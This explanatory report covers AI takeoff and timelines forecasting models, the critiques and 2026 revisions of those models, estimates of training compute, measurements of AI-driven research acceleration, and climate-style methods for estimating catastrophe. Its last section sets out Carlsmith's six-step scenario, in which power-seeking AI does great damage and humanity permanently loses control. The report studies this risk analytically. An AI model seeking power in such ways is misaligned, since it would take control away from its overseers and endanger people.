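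Epoch AI used a planner to keep the model simple and to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. In the standard version, the planner foresees the future perfectly. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that launched the model, reported that investment in compute might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Simulated economic growth rose to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. With the default parameters, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI called unrealistic. An optional add-on makes investors uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, which should restrain their spending.

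### What GATE leaves out

GATE's omissions bias its growth projections in both directions. The model has no technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow. It makes growth too fast by assuming that software alone can replace people at every task, when many tasks would need robots. It also assumes that training data never runs short and that no new kinds of work appear as old ones disappear.

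Epoch AI published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who praised GATE's treatment of hardware and software and recommended publication in an economics journal. His main objection was that GATE fixes the degree to which tasks complement each other. An AI that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later supervise or replace her, so the relationship between people and machines could change during the decades GATE covers. Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if this happened. He also wanted Epoch AI to explain why it chose certain functional forms, especially for the cost of expanding hardware quickly.

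Golub's other objection is that companies ignore the risks they impose on others, such as loss of control over weapons, so slowing AI down might be good for society. GATE has no equation for these losses. It does have an add-on for the benefits of research that spill over to people who didn't pay for it. A planner who ignores these benefits invests too little in AI. A user can therefore run GATE to find out whether the world underinvests in AI, but not whether it overinvests. The complex climate models that omit climate damage have the same limitation.

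Epoch AI also published a second review by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on the paper. He thought that GATE handled the financing of chip factories better than earlier models but made "fatal assumptions" about the factors that matter most in a takeoff. These factors include how returns to software research fall near the limits, how much better AI becomes at research as it improves, and whether very capable AI could build factories faster. As far as he could tell, the assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance.

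The research equation at least partly supports Greenblatt. Epoch AI chose money as its input to avoid tracking human and AI researchers separately, and suggested that users could adjust λ to reflect human bottlenecks. But a brilliant AI researcher and a mediocre one have the same effect on H and S if they cost the same. AI speeds up research in GATE mainly by making the world richer, so the model largely lacks the short route through the feedback loop. Greenblatt found that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much milder than the takeoff he considered most likely. He couldn't work out which parameters were responsible, and suspected that no setting on the website would reproduce his view. If he was right, the disagreement reflects structural uncertainty, and giving users more parameters to adjust won't settle it.

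### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focused much more on the short route. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues told the story of a takeoff in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two years. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Alongside the story, they published a model of when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply.

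The simpler of the model's two methods starts from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks it has also timed people doing. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The modellers put this horizon at 15 minutes at the start of 2025 and estimated that it was doubling about every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland set the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at 10 years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The modellers then shortened the predicted time to reach that horizon to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

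The most important choice was the shape of the curve. In one version, the horizon doubled at a steady pace, not counting any help from AI research. In another, which got 45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a seemingly small change with a drastic effect.

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second then takes 5.4 months, the third about 4.9, and so on. The total time for n doublings is 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 60.

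| Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 12 | 72 months | 43 months |
| 16 | 96 months | 49 months |
| 46 | 276 months | 59.5 months |
| Infinitely many | never | 60 months |

Needing 12 doublings instead of 10 adds 12 months under steady doubling but only about 4 under the accelerating curve. Starting from 15 minutes, 10 doublings reach 256 hours, roughly the month and a half of work that Jurkovic required of a superhuman coder. Lifland required 10 years, which takes about 16 doublings. This 80-fold difference would put their dates three years apart under steady doubling and 10 months apart under the accelerating curve.

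The accelerating curve makes the forecast less sensitive to the number of doublings needed, but much more sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each takes only 5% less, 10 doublings take 48 months instead of 39, and the time by which all doublings finish rises from 60 months to 120.

### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, including its code. He objected most to the accelerating curve, which reaches an infinite time horizon at a fixed date, whatever the starting horizon. The model included no uncertainty in the 10% that determines this date. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The change adds about 36 doublings, but as the table shows,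 the later ones take almost no time.

METR's data couldn't justify the choice of curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Climate economists have the same problem with the damage function, because curves that agree at 2°C of warming can differ widely at 7°C.

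He also ran the model backwards. It implied that help from AI had made AI research 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was between 3% and 30%. For the second method, AI 2027 described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the code instead used a date the forecasters had entered by hand. At first titotal wrote that they had failed to disclose this parameter, but he withdrew the charge after they pointed out that it appeared in a table. The best-known graph of AI 2027's forecast didn't come from the model either. The forecasters had drawn it separately as an illustration.

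Lifland and his co-authors made several corrections during the year and replied at length towards the end. They disagreed with most of the critique but paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The backward run exposed a real bug. In the model, AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. The code used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06, as the halfway point. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1, which were 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back, which gives 1.87. Fixing this alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by 9 months. This fix, corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the authors' own moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

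The modelers responded to the nanosecond test by saying that doubling speed should depend on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In the example above, starting 36 doublings lower would stretch the first doubling from 6 months to more than 20 years. This is a fair answer, but users of the code had to know to make the second change themselves.

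The authors defended the accelerating curve itself and said they should have given it more weight. They offered two arguments.

- An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of compute, the curve has to become vertical at some point.
- Very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a 1,000-year project probably needs to learn little more for a 2,000-year one.

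titotal had rejected the idea of an infinite horizon, since taken literally it describes a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. Much of this dispute comes from different definitions. The authors measure a task by how long people take over it, so an AI that can do everything people can do has no limit. Others think of the horizon as the difficulty of the task itself, and some tasks will always be too hard.

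Even on the authors' definition, the first argument shows only that the curve must steepen somewhere. Horizons could double steadily until they reached several years and then grow much faster. That would be consistent with the argument but give a much later date. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks to months. He acknowledged that by this standard the function was too aggressive at short horizons, but had found no better one that was equally simple.

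The authors made a stronger argument when they said that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal could find the bug only because the authors had published their code. But their argument is a reason to build a model, and titotal's main complaint was about how much confidence readers would place in this one.

### The AI Futures Model

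In December 2025 the group replaced its separate timelines and takeoff models with a single three-stage model.

1. Developers automate coding. The stage ends with an automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. As in the old model, METR's time horizons largely determine how much progress this takes.
2. AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researchers and companies no longer need people for AI research.
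3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, or until progress slows and has to wait for more compute.

The same equations apply throughout. With median parameters, the old timelines model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the steady one. The new model gave December 2031, three to five years later.

About two years of the five-year gap came from changes to the feedback loop. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast for ever. In the new one, each improvement is harder to find than the last, an effect that φ represents in GATE. The modellers also lowered their estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, partly by removing the bug. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did revised parameters, mostly for time horizons.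 The last year came from recognising that researchers need compute to run experiments, so extra coders don't help much once all the chips are in use. The modellers wrote that these changes to the model had affected their views more than the new evidence had.

Whether the third stage becomes an explosion depends on the ratio from Davidson's loop. In the old takeoff model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, where only research taste improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months, ten doublings take 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years at 1.2. The ratio is far from certain, and it came out below 1 in 38% of the new model's simulations. The full model also includes growing compute, which makes takeoff faster than the ratio alone suggests.

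METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, against 8 in METR's alternative. Changing only one of the 33, the rate at which doublings get easier, could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR cautioned that complex models can be more accurate but are also harder to understand and easier to overfit. The AI Futures group had already told titotal that if they left a factor out of the model, they would have to adjust for it by intuition, and they thought including it was more transparent. This is reasonable as long as readers can tell which of the 33 parameter values are also based on intuition.

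### Measured and chosen assumptions

The group warns on its website that only some of the parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. GATE's parameters are a similar mix.

| Assumption | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI chip costs about $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second | GATE | Measured |
| The compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months | GATE | Estimated from past AI systems |
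| Chips lose about 30% of their capacity a year | GATE | Estimated from past hardware |
| Time horizons of existing AI systems | Both AI Futures models | Measured, with wide error bars |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | GATE | Worked out backwards, so that spending on compute matches the real figure |
| Maximum compute the Earth can cool | GATE | Physics, plus a choice to allow 1% of the energy arriving from the sun |
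| Compute needed for full automation | GATE | Chosen, with the human brain as a rough guide |
| Time horizon needed to automate coding | Both AI Futures models | Chosen |
| How much easier each doubling gets | Both AI Futures models | Chosen, with loose checks against past data |
| Research responds only to money | GATE | Chosen for simplicity |

The measured entries mostly describe AI as it is now. The entries for how far more capable AI will behave had to be chosen, because nobody can measure a system that doesn't exist. The date depends largely on these chosen entries. An error of a third in the price of a chip changes GATE's compute by much less than a factor of ten, whereas reasonable people could disagree by several factors of ten about the compute needed for full automation.

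The parameter φ is somewhere in between. Economists can use decades of data on spending and progress to estimate how fast research has become harder. But people did all of that research, and the models apply the estimate to a period in which AI does most of the research.

### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project has updated its model several times. The first update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reflected both new measurements and a new judgment. Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5, mainly because METR's newer data showed faster growth. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from 3 years to 1, because the new AI system Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The forecasts moved about a year and a half earlier.

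By August the modellers wanted to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what horizon would correspond to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon would. They added two other ways of estimating when it would arrive. One was to extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they preferred, was to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

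The basic version of the uplift method has three parameters, which Kokotajlo set at 2 for current uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20 for the uplift of an automated coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the modellers extrapolate uplift minus 1. This has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds only about 4 months. If current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take 44 months to reach 20. The basic version has no accelerating curve, and most of the uncertainty shifts to the present, where researchers can at least try to measure it.

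All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging, but the group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the parameters. The methods are also less independent than they look, because each sets only the point at which coding becomes automated and all three share the rest of the model.

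The encouragement lasted less than three months. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from a new METR report that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping the equations and parameter ranges and discarding every simulation that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for AI that can replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. This filtering is a sensible use of new evidence if the equations are right and the group had merely thought the true parameters unlikely. If the equations are wrong, a run can match the figure for November and still be wrong about what follows. Filtering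 can't correct the equations, just as sampling from the DICE damage function can't change the shape of its curve. The group also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They looked for the cause of the miss in both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion.

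## Compute and research-speed inputs that outsiders must estimate

Lifland and colleagues couldn't measure the speed of research at Anthropic themselves, so they relied on METR. Takeoff models also need figures for compute, and developers often don't publish those either. Some AI laws depend on compute figures too, because they apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

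### Estimating training compute

Compute is easier to estimate than research speed because it is the product of four factors:

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds of training

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed GATE assumes for a leading chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so the developer gets perhaps 40% of their full speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

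An outsider might know none of these factors exactly. All but one of the ranges below are illustrative. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as the typical share of capacity that large training runs use. The range for chip speed reflects different number formats, since a chip can do more operations per second if it stores each number less precisely.

| Factor | First guess | Plausible range | Compute if only this factor changes |
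|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 50,000 to 150,000 | 1.6 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 to 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of capacity used | 40% | 30% to 50% | 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Days of training | 90 | 60 to 120 | 2.1 to 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

The total is 7.8 × 10²⁵ with every factor at its lowest and 1.6 × 10²⁷ with every factor at its highest, a 20-fold difference. But all four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 7.6 × 10²⁶, a less than fivefold difference. An analyst who takes both the number of chips and the length of training from the same leaked document, however, can't count on the errors to cancel out.

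Epoch AI prefers another method when a developer has described the model itself. It multiplies the number of adjustable weights in the model by the number of training examples (for a language model, the words or word fragments it reads) and then by six, because each weight requires two operations to process an example and four more to learn from it. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion word fragments would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This method doesn't require guessing what share of the hardware's capacity was used. However, if a model uses only some of its weights at a time, counting all of them gives too high a figure.

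When developers disclose very little, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models with known compute. This method overestimates the compute used by developers with unusually good algorithms. Epoch AI warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, since that would be circular. The IPCC's range for climate damage was circular in the same way.

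### How Epoch AI marks its confidence

Epoch AI's public database, last updated on 24 November 2026, covers more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Entries include notes on how staff made the estimate and one of three confidence labels. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is labelled Speculative because Epoch AI had only secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch AI puts a small question mark beside such models on its graphs so that readers don't take the points as precise.

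The labels once described these factors as limits on the error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the group redefined them as 90% confidence intervals, so about one true value in ten should fall outside. Each entry has a single label for compute, model size and the amount of training data, and it reflects whichever of the three is least certain. A well-documented compute figure can therefore carry a low-confidence label because the model's size is unknown.

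Epoch AI also discloses a smaller source of error. It uses a language model to help fill in the number format of each entry, and found a 4% error rate when it checked 192 models. A wrong format changes the chip speed in the formula. For MedBERT, a medical model, not knowing the format and a related hardware setting left the compute uncertain by a factor of four.

For the newest systems, Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track the computing power, electricity use and construction of large data centres (Epoch AI, 2026). This is good evidence of how much compute a company could use, but weaker evidence of how much it uses for training, because the company may use most of the chips to serve customers or run experiments.

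Takeoff modellers rely heavily on Epoch AI's data. Lifland told Epoch AI that his group had used its index of AI capabilities to set the rate of software progress in a forthcoming model, and Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, sat on Epoch AI's board as of January 2026. If two takeoff models agree, the reason may be that they share an error in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have paid Epoch AI for work, and Epoch AI lists its funders, clients and conflicts of interest on its website.

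### Counting models above a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer usually knows whether its model exceeds a threshold, but an outsider may not. The table applies each of Epoch AI's labels to a model with an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly midway between the two thresholds on a logarithmic scale. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve on that scale.

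| Label | 90% range | Chance of being below 10²⁵ | Chance of being above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ | 5% | 4% |
| Likely | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 22% | 19% |
| Speculative | 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 28% |

An outsider can say little about which law applies to a model if the estimate of its training compute is Speculative. Epoch AI also records compute for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, in a separate column. A regulator whose law counts fine-tuning would have to add the two figures together.

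Regulators also need to know how many models to expect so they can hire enough people to oversee them. One extrapolation of recent trends gives a 90% range of 103 to 306 released models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For models above 10²⁶, the 90% range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. The method has to account for both how much compute developers have and how they divide it among models, because 10²⁷ operations could train a hundred models at 10²⁵ or only one at 10²⁷.

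Epoch AI's own projection, based on investment and the distribution of compute, also shows the number of models above any fixed compute threshold growing at an increasing rate. But it covers only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations. Epoch AI expects this to undercount models well behind the leaders, which developers are also less likely to document. A count from the database in 2026 would be only a loose check on either forecast, because it would miss the same models and rely on estimated compute for many of the rest.

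A fixed threshold also becomes easier to cross every year. Epoch AI's November figures show computing capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year. If a developer's training runs grew at that rate, they would go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half years. Lawmakers could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, which would keep the number of covered models steadier. But then everyone would need to know the size of that run, and its developer probably has more reason than most to keep it secret.

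### What Google DeepMind reported

No simple formula gives the effect of AI on research speed. Measuring it is difficult because there is no identical laboratory working without AI to use as a comparison.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

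In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. According to figures the article cites from the October report, AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

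The two statements could both be true. A steady index shows that the pace hasn't changed, but it doesn't show what the pace would have been without AI. Suppose research became 1.5 times as hard while AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive. The index would rise exactly as before, and a third of the progress would be due to AI. The AI Futures Model includes both effects, so its users would be mistaken to read "no acceleration" as "no help from AI". They also need a number, so "a major factor" isn't much use to them.

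### What METR found at Anthropic

METR produced such a number for Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the investigation. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

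The doubling is much less certain than it sounds. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A takeoff modeller also has to turn the 80% into a speed-up from AI alone, for example by raising the total speed-up to the power of 0.8. A total of 2 then becomes 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in November. A total of 1.4 becomes 1.3, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 becomes 1.08 to 2.3. If the AI Futures group had used 1.3 instead of 1.7, it would have kept a different set of simulations, probably with later dates.

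The result also depends on the period used for comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI had already noticed a possible acceleration in AI capabilities around April 2024. If that acceleration was real, progress was already fast during METR's baseline period, and a comparison with earlier years would give a larger speed-up.

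Outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, which the National Academies could not do for some of the damage estimates in DICE and PAGE. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have settled the matter.

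Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its own threshold for this kind of speed-up. The company has to judge whether overall progress is, or soon will be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its stock-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the redacted material. Her conclusion fits the central estimate, but the range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends well below and well above two.

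### Other measurements

Simple measures of output give larger figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. But the extra code isn't necessarily useful, since people also start writing programs that weren't worth the effort before. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase plausibly implies that researchers are about 2.1 times as productive (the natural logarithm of 8). In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

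Workers may also misjudge their own speed. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

METR tried to run a newer version of the trial and couldn't get reliable results, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They also held back tasks they would hate to do by hand. Leaving out those tasks can hide a large effect. If AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it cuts her total time by a quarter, assuming the tasks take equally long. If she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the measured effect is zero. METR (2026) suggested that shorter, more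 intensive experiments might get better compliance.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for acceleration in public test results. Three of its four measures showed it, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. The fourth, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models. These results support METR's finding that progress has sped up on well-defined tasks, but they can't identify the cause. Test results may also become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

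*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed that companies track other signs of automation, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than to people. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive, so the figure would need context. Companies already have the accounts to calculate it.

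### Labelling a compute forecast

A forecaster can't make companies publish these figures, but she can label each input she uses as "measured" if someone recorded it, "inferred" if she calculated it from something recorded, or "assumed" if she chose it.

| Entry | Usual label | What readers need with it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a chip | Measured | The number format |
| Number of chips | Inferred from permits, images or press reports | The source and a range |
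| Share of capacity used | Assumed, unless the developer reports it | The range, such as 30% to 50% |
| Length of training | Inferred or assumed | Whether it shares a source with the number of chips |
| Share of chips used for training | Assumed | The effect of a higher or lower share |
| Future growth in spending | Assumed | The years behind the trend |
| Speed-up of research by AI | Inferred | The baseline period and the part credited to AI |

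A forecaster should give the total the same label as its weakest factor. In the 100,000-chip example, the speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second might come from the manufacturer's documents, but if the forecaster guessed the 90 days, then 3.1 × 10²⁶ is an assumption too. Takeoff modellers who use her total should keep the label, since they may otherwise treat the total as data.

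## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

Almost every input to a catastrophic-risk model would be labelled "assumed", because nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened. Climate economists faced this problem before AI researchers did. Pindyck criticised the discount rates and damage functions in integrated assessment models, and also argued that economists can learn nothing from these models about catastrophes, the outcomes that matter most. He defined a catastrophe as a very large fall in human welfare, whatever rise in temperature causes it. Economists cannot reliably predict such a fall using damage functions fitted to mild warming.

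Leaving out even unlikely catastrophes can distort an estimate. Suppose warming has a 98% chance of costing 2% of output and a 2% chance of costing 60%. The expected loss is 3.2% of output, and the unlikely case accounts for more than a third of it. Pindyck's criticism was slightly too broad, since PAGE did include an abrupt loss, though it was poorly justified.

### Fat tails

Martin Weitzman, who had suggested the alternative damage function, thought the chance of extreme warming could matter more than the discount rate. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he drew on 22 studies of climate sensitivity and guessed that a doubling of greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming. He called such figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". His argument depended on how quickly the probability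 falls as the outcome gets worse, not on these figures.

The tail of a probability distribution is the part far from the middle. Probabilities fall exponentially or faster in a thin tail, as in a bell curve, and more slowly in a fat tail. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a thin-tailed curve and a fat-tailed curve to the same two probabilities for climate sensitivity: a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

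| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat-tailed curve | Thin-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

Between 6°C and 12°C, the probability falls by a factor of about 8 on the first curve and by a factor of more than 60 million on the second. Scientists have little evidence for choosing between the two curves, because most of what they can observe concerns the middle of the distribution.

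Weitzman also gave a reason to expect fat tails. Suppose climate sensitivity follows a bell curve, but scientists think its standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the middle estimate) is equally likely to be 1°C or 3°C. If they use the average, 2°C, the chance of an outcome at least 8°C above the middle estimate is about 1 in 32,000. If they instead average the chances calculated for 1°C and 3°C, it is about 1 in 520. Uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely, and if the spread could take any value, the tail can become fat.

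How much people should pay to avoid a catastrophe then depends on a race between falling probabilities and rising damage. A simple case shows how. With η at 2, the share of income that people would give up to remove a risk entirely is:

share = 1 − 1 / (1 − p + p / (1 − L))

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe and L is the share of income lost if it happens. The table uses the two probabilities for 10°C or more and ignores discounting. The 19% in the first row is Weitzman's figure for the loss at 10°C in DICE. He added that Nordhaus never meant the model's damage function to be used at such temperatures.

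| Income lost in the catastrophe | Worth paying, fat tail | Worth paying, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.3% of income | Under 0.0001% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.0006% |
| 99% | 58% | 0.007% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 0.07% |

In the limit, people facing a fat tail would give up everything they have, a result Weitzman named the dismal theorem. Critics replied that nobody would pay that much and that a model with an infinite answer must be wrong. Weitzman accepted only the first objection. Economists can make the answer finite by capping the possible loss, but the answer then depends on the cap. In the table, raising the loss from 90% to 99.9% raises the payment from 11% of income to 93%, and economists could not determine from any data which loss to use.

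Pindyck objected that a fat tail doesn't by itself justify large emissions cuts, and Weitzman made much the same point. The first row supports this. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, a 19% loss leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. The tail matters only when combined with a damage function that allows for ruin.

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere long after emissions stop, which weakens the argument that governments could wait and act if warming turned out to be severe. Weitzman cited calculations in which its concentration peaks at 800 parts per million, emissions then stop completely, and the level is still about 650 a century later. He wanted economists to publish results for several functional forms at the extremes and to be more modest about all of them. This is good advice, but it doesn't give officials a single number to use.

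### Pindyck's alternative

Pindyck suggested estimating the probabilities and losses directly instead of using large models. An analyst would list possible catastrophes by how much of the world's productive capital each would destroy, attach probabilities that a range of economists and climate scientists found plausible, and then calculate the value of preventing them. If that value was large under any reasonable discounting assumptions, there would be a case for strict limits on emissions.

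He compared this to the Cold War, when analysts had no data to estimate the probability of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He thought their rough judgements had still helped governments weigh arms control agreements. Under his proposal, nobody could mistake the inputs for measurements. But the proposal assumes that experts will find roughly the same numbers plausible, and experts disagree about which numbers are plausible for AI.

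### Carlsmith's six steps

Weitzman listed "runaway rogue computers" among a handful of other threats that might each deserve a rough estimate. Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced one for AI in 2021. He divided an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the condition that the earlier ones had happened:

1. Developers become able to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how to gain power.
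2. They have strong incentives to build it.
3. Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and later paid for a survey of 21 superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range forecasts. The table includes estimates from two of the reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo (later of the AI Futures Project) and the philosopher David Thorstad.

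| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Another reviewer, Nate Soares, put the total above 77%, more than three million times Thorstad's figure. Carlsmith raised his own original estimate of 5% to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report.

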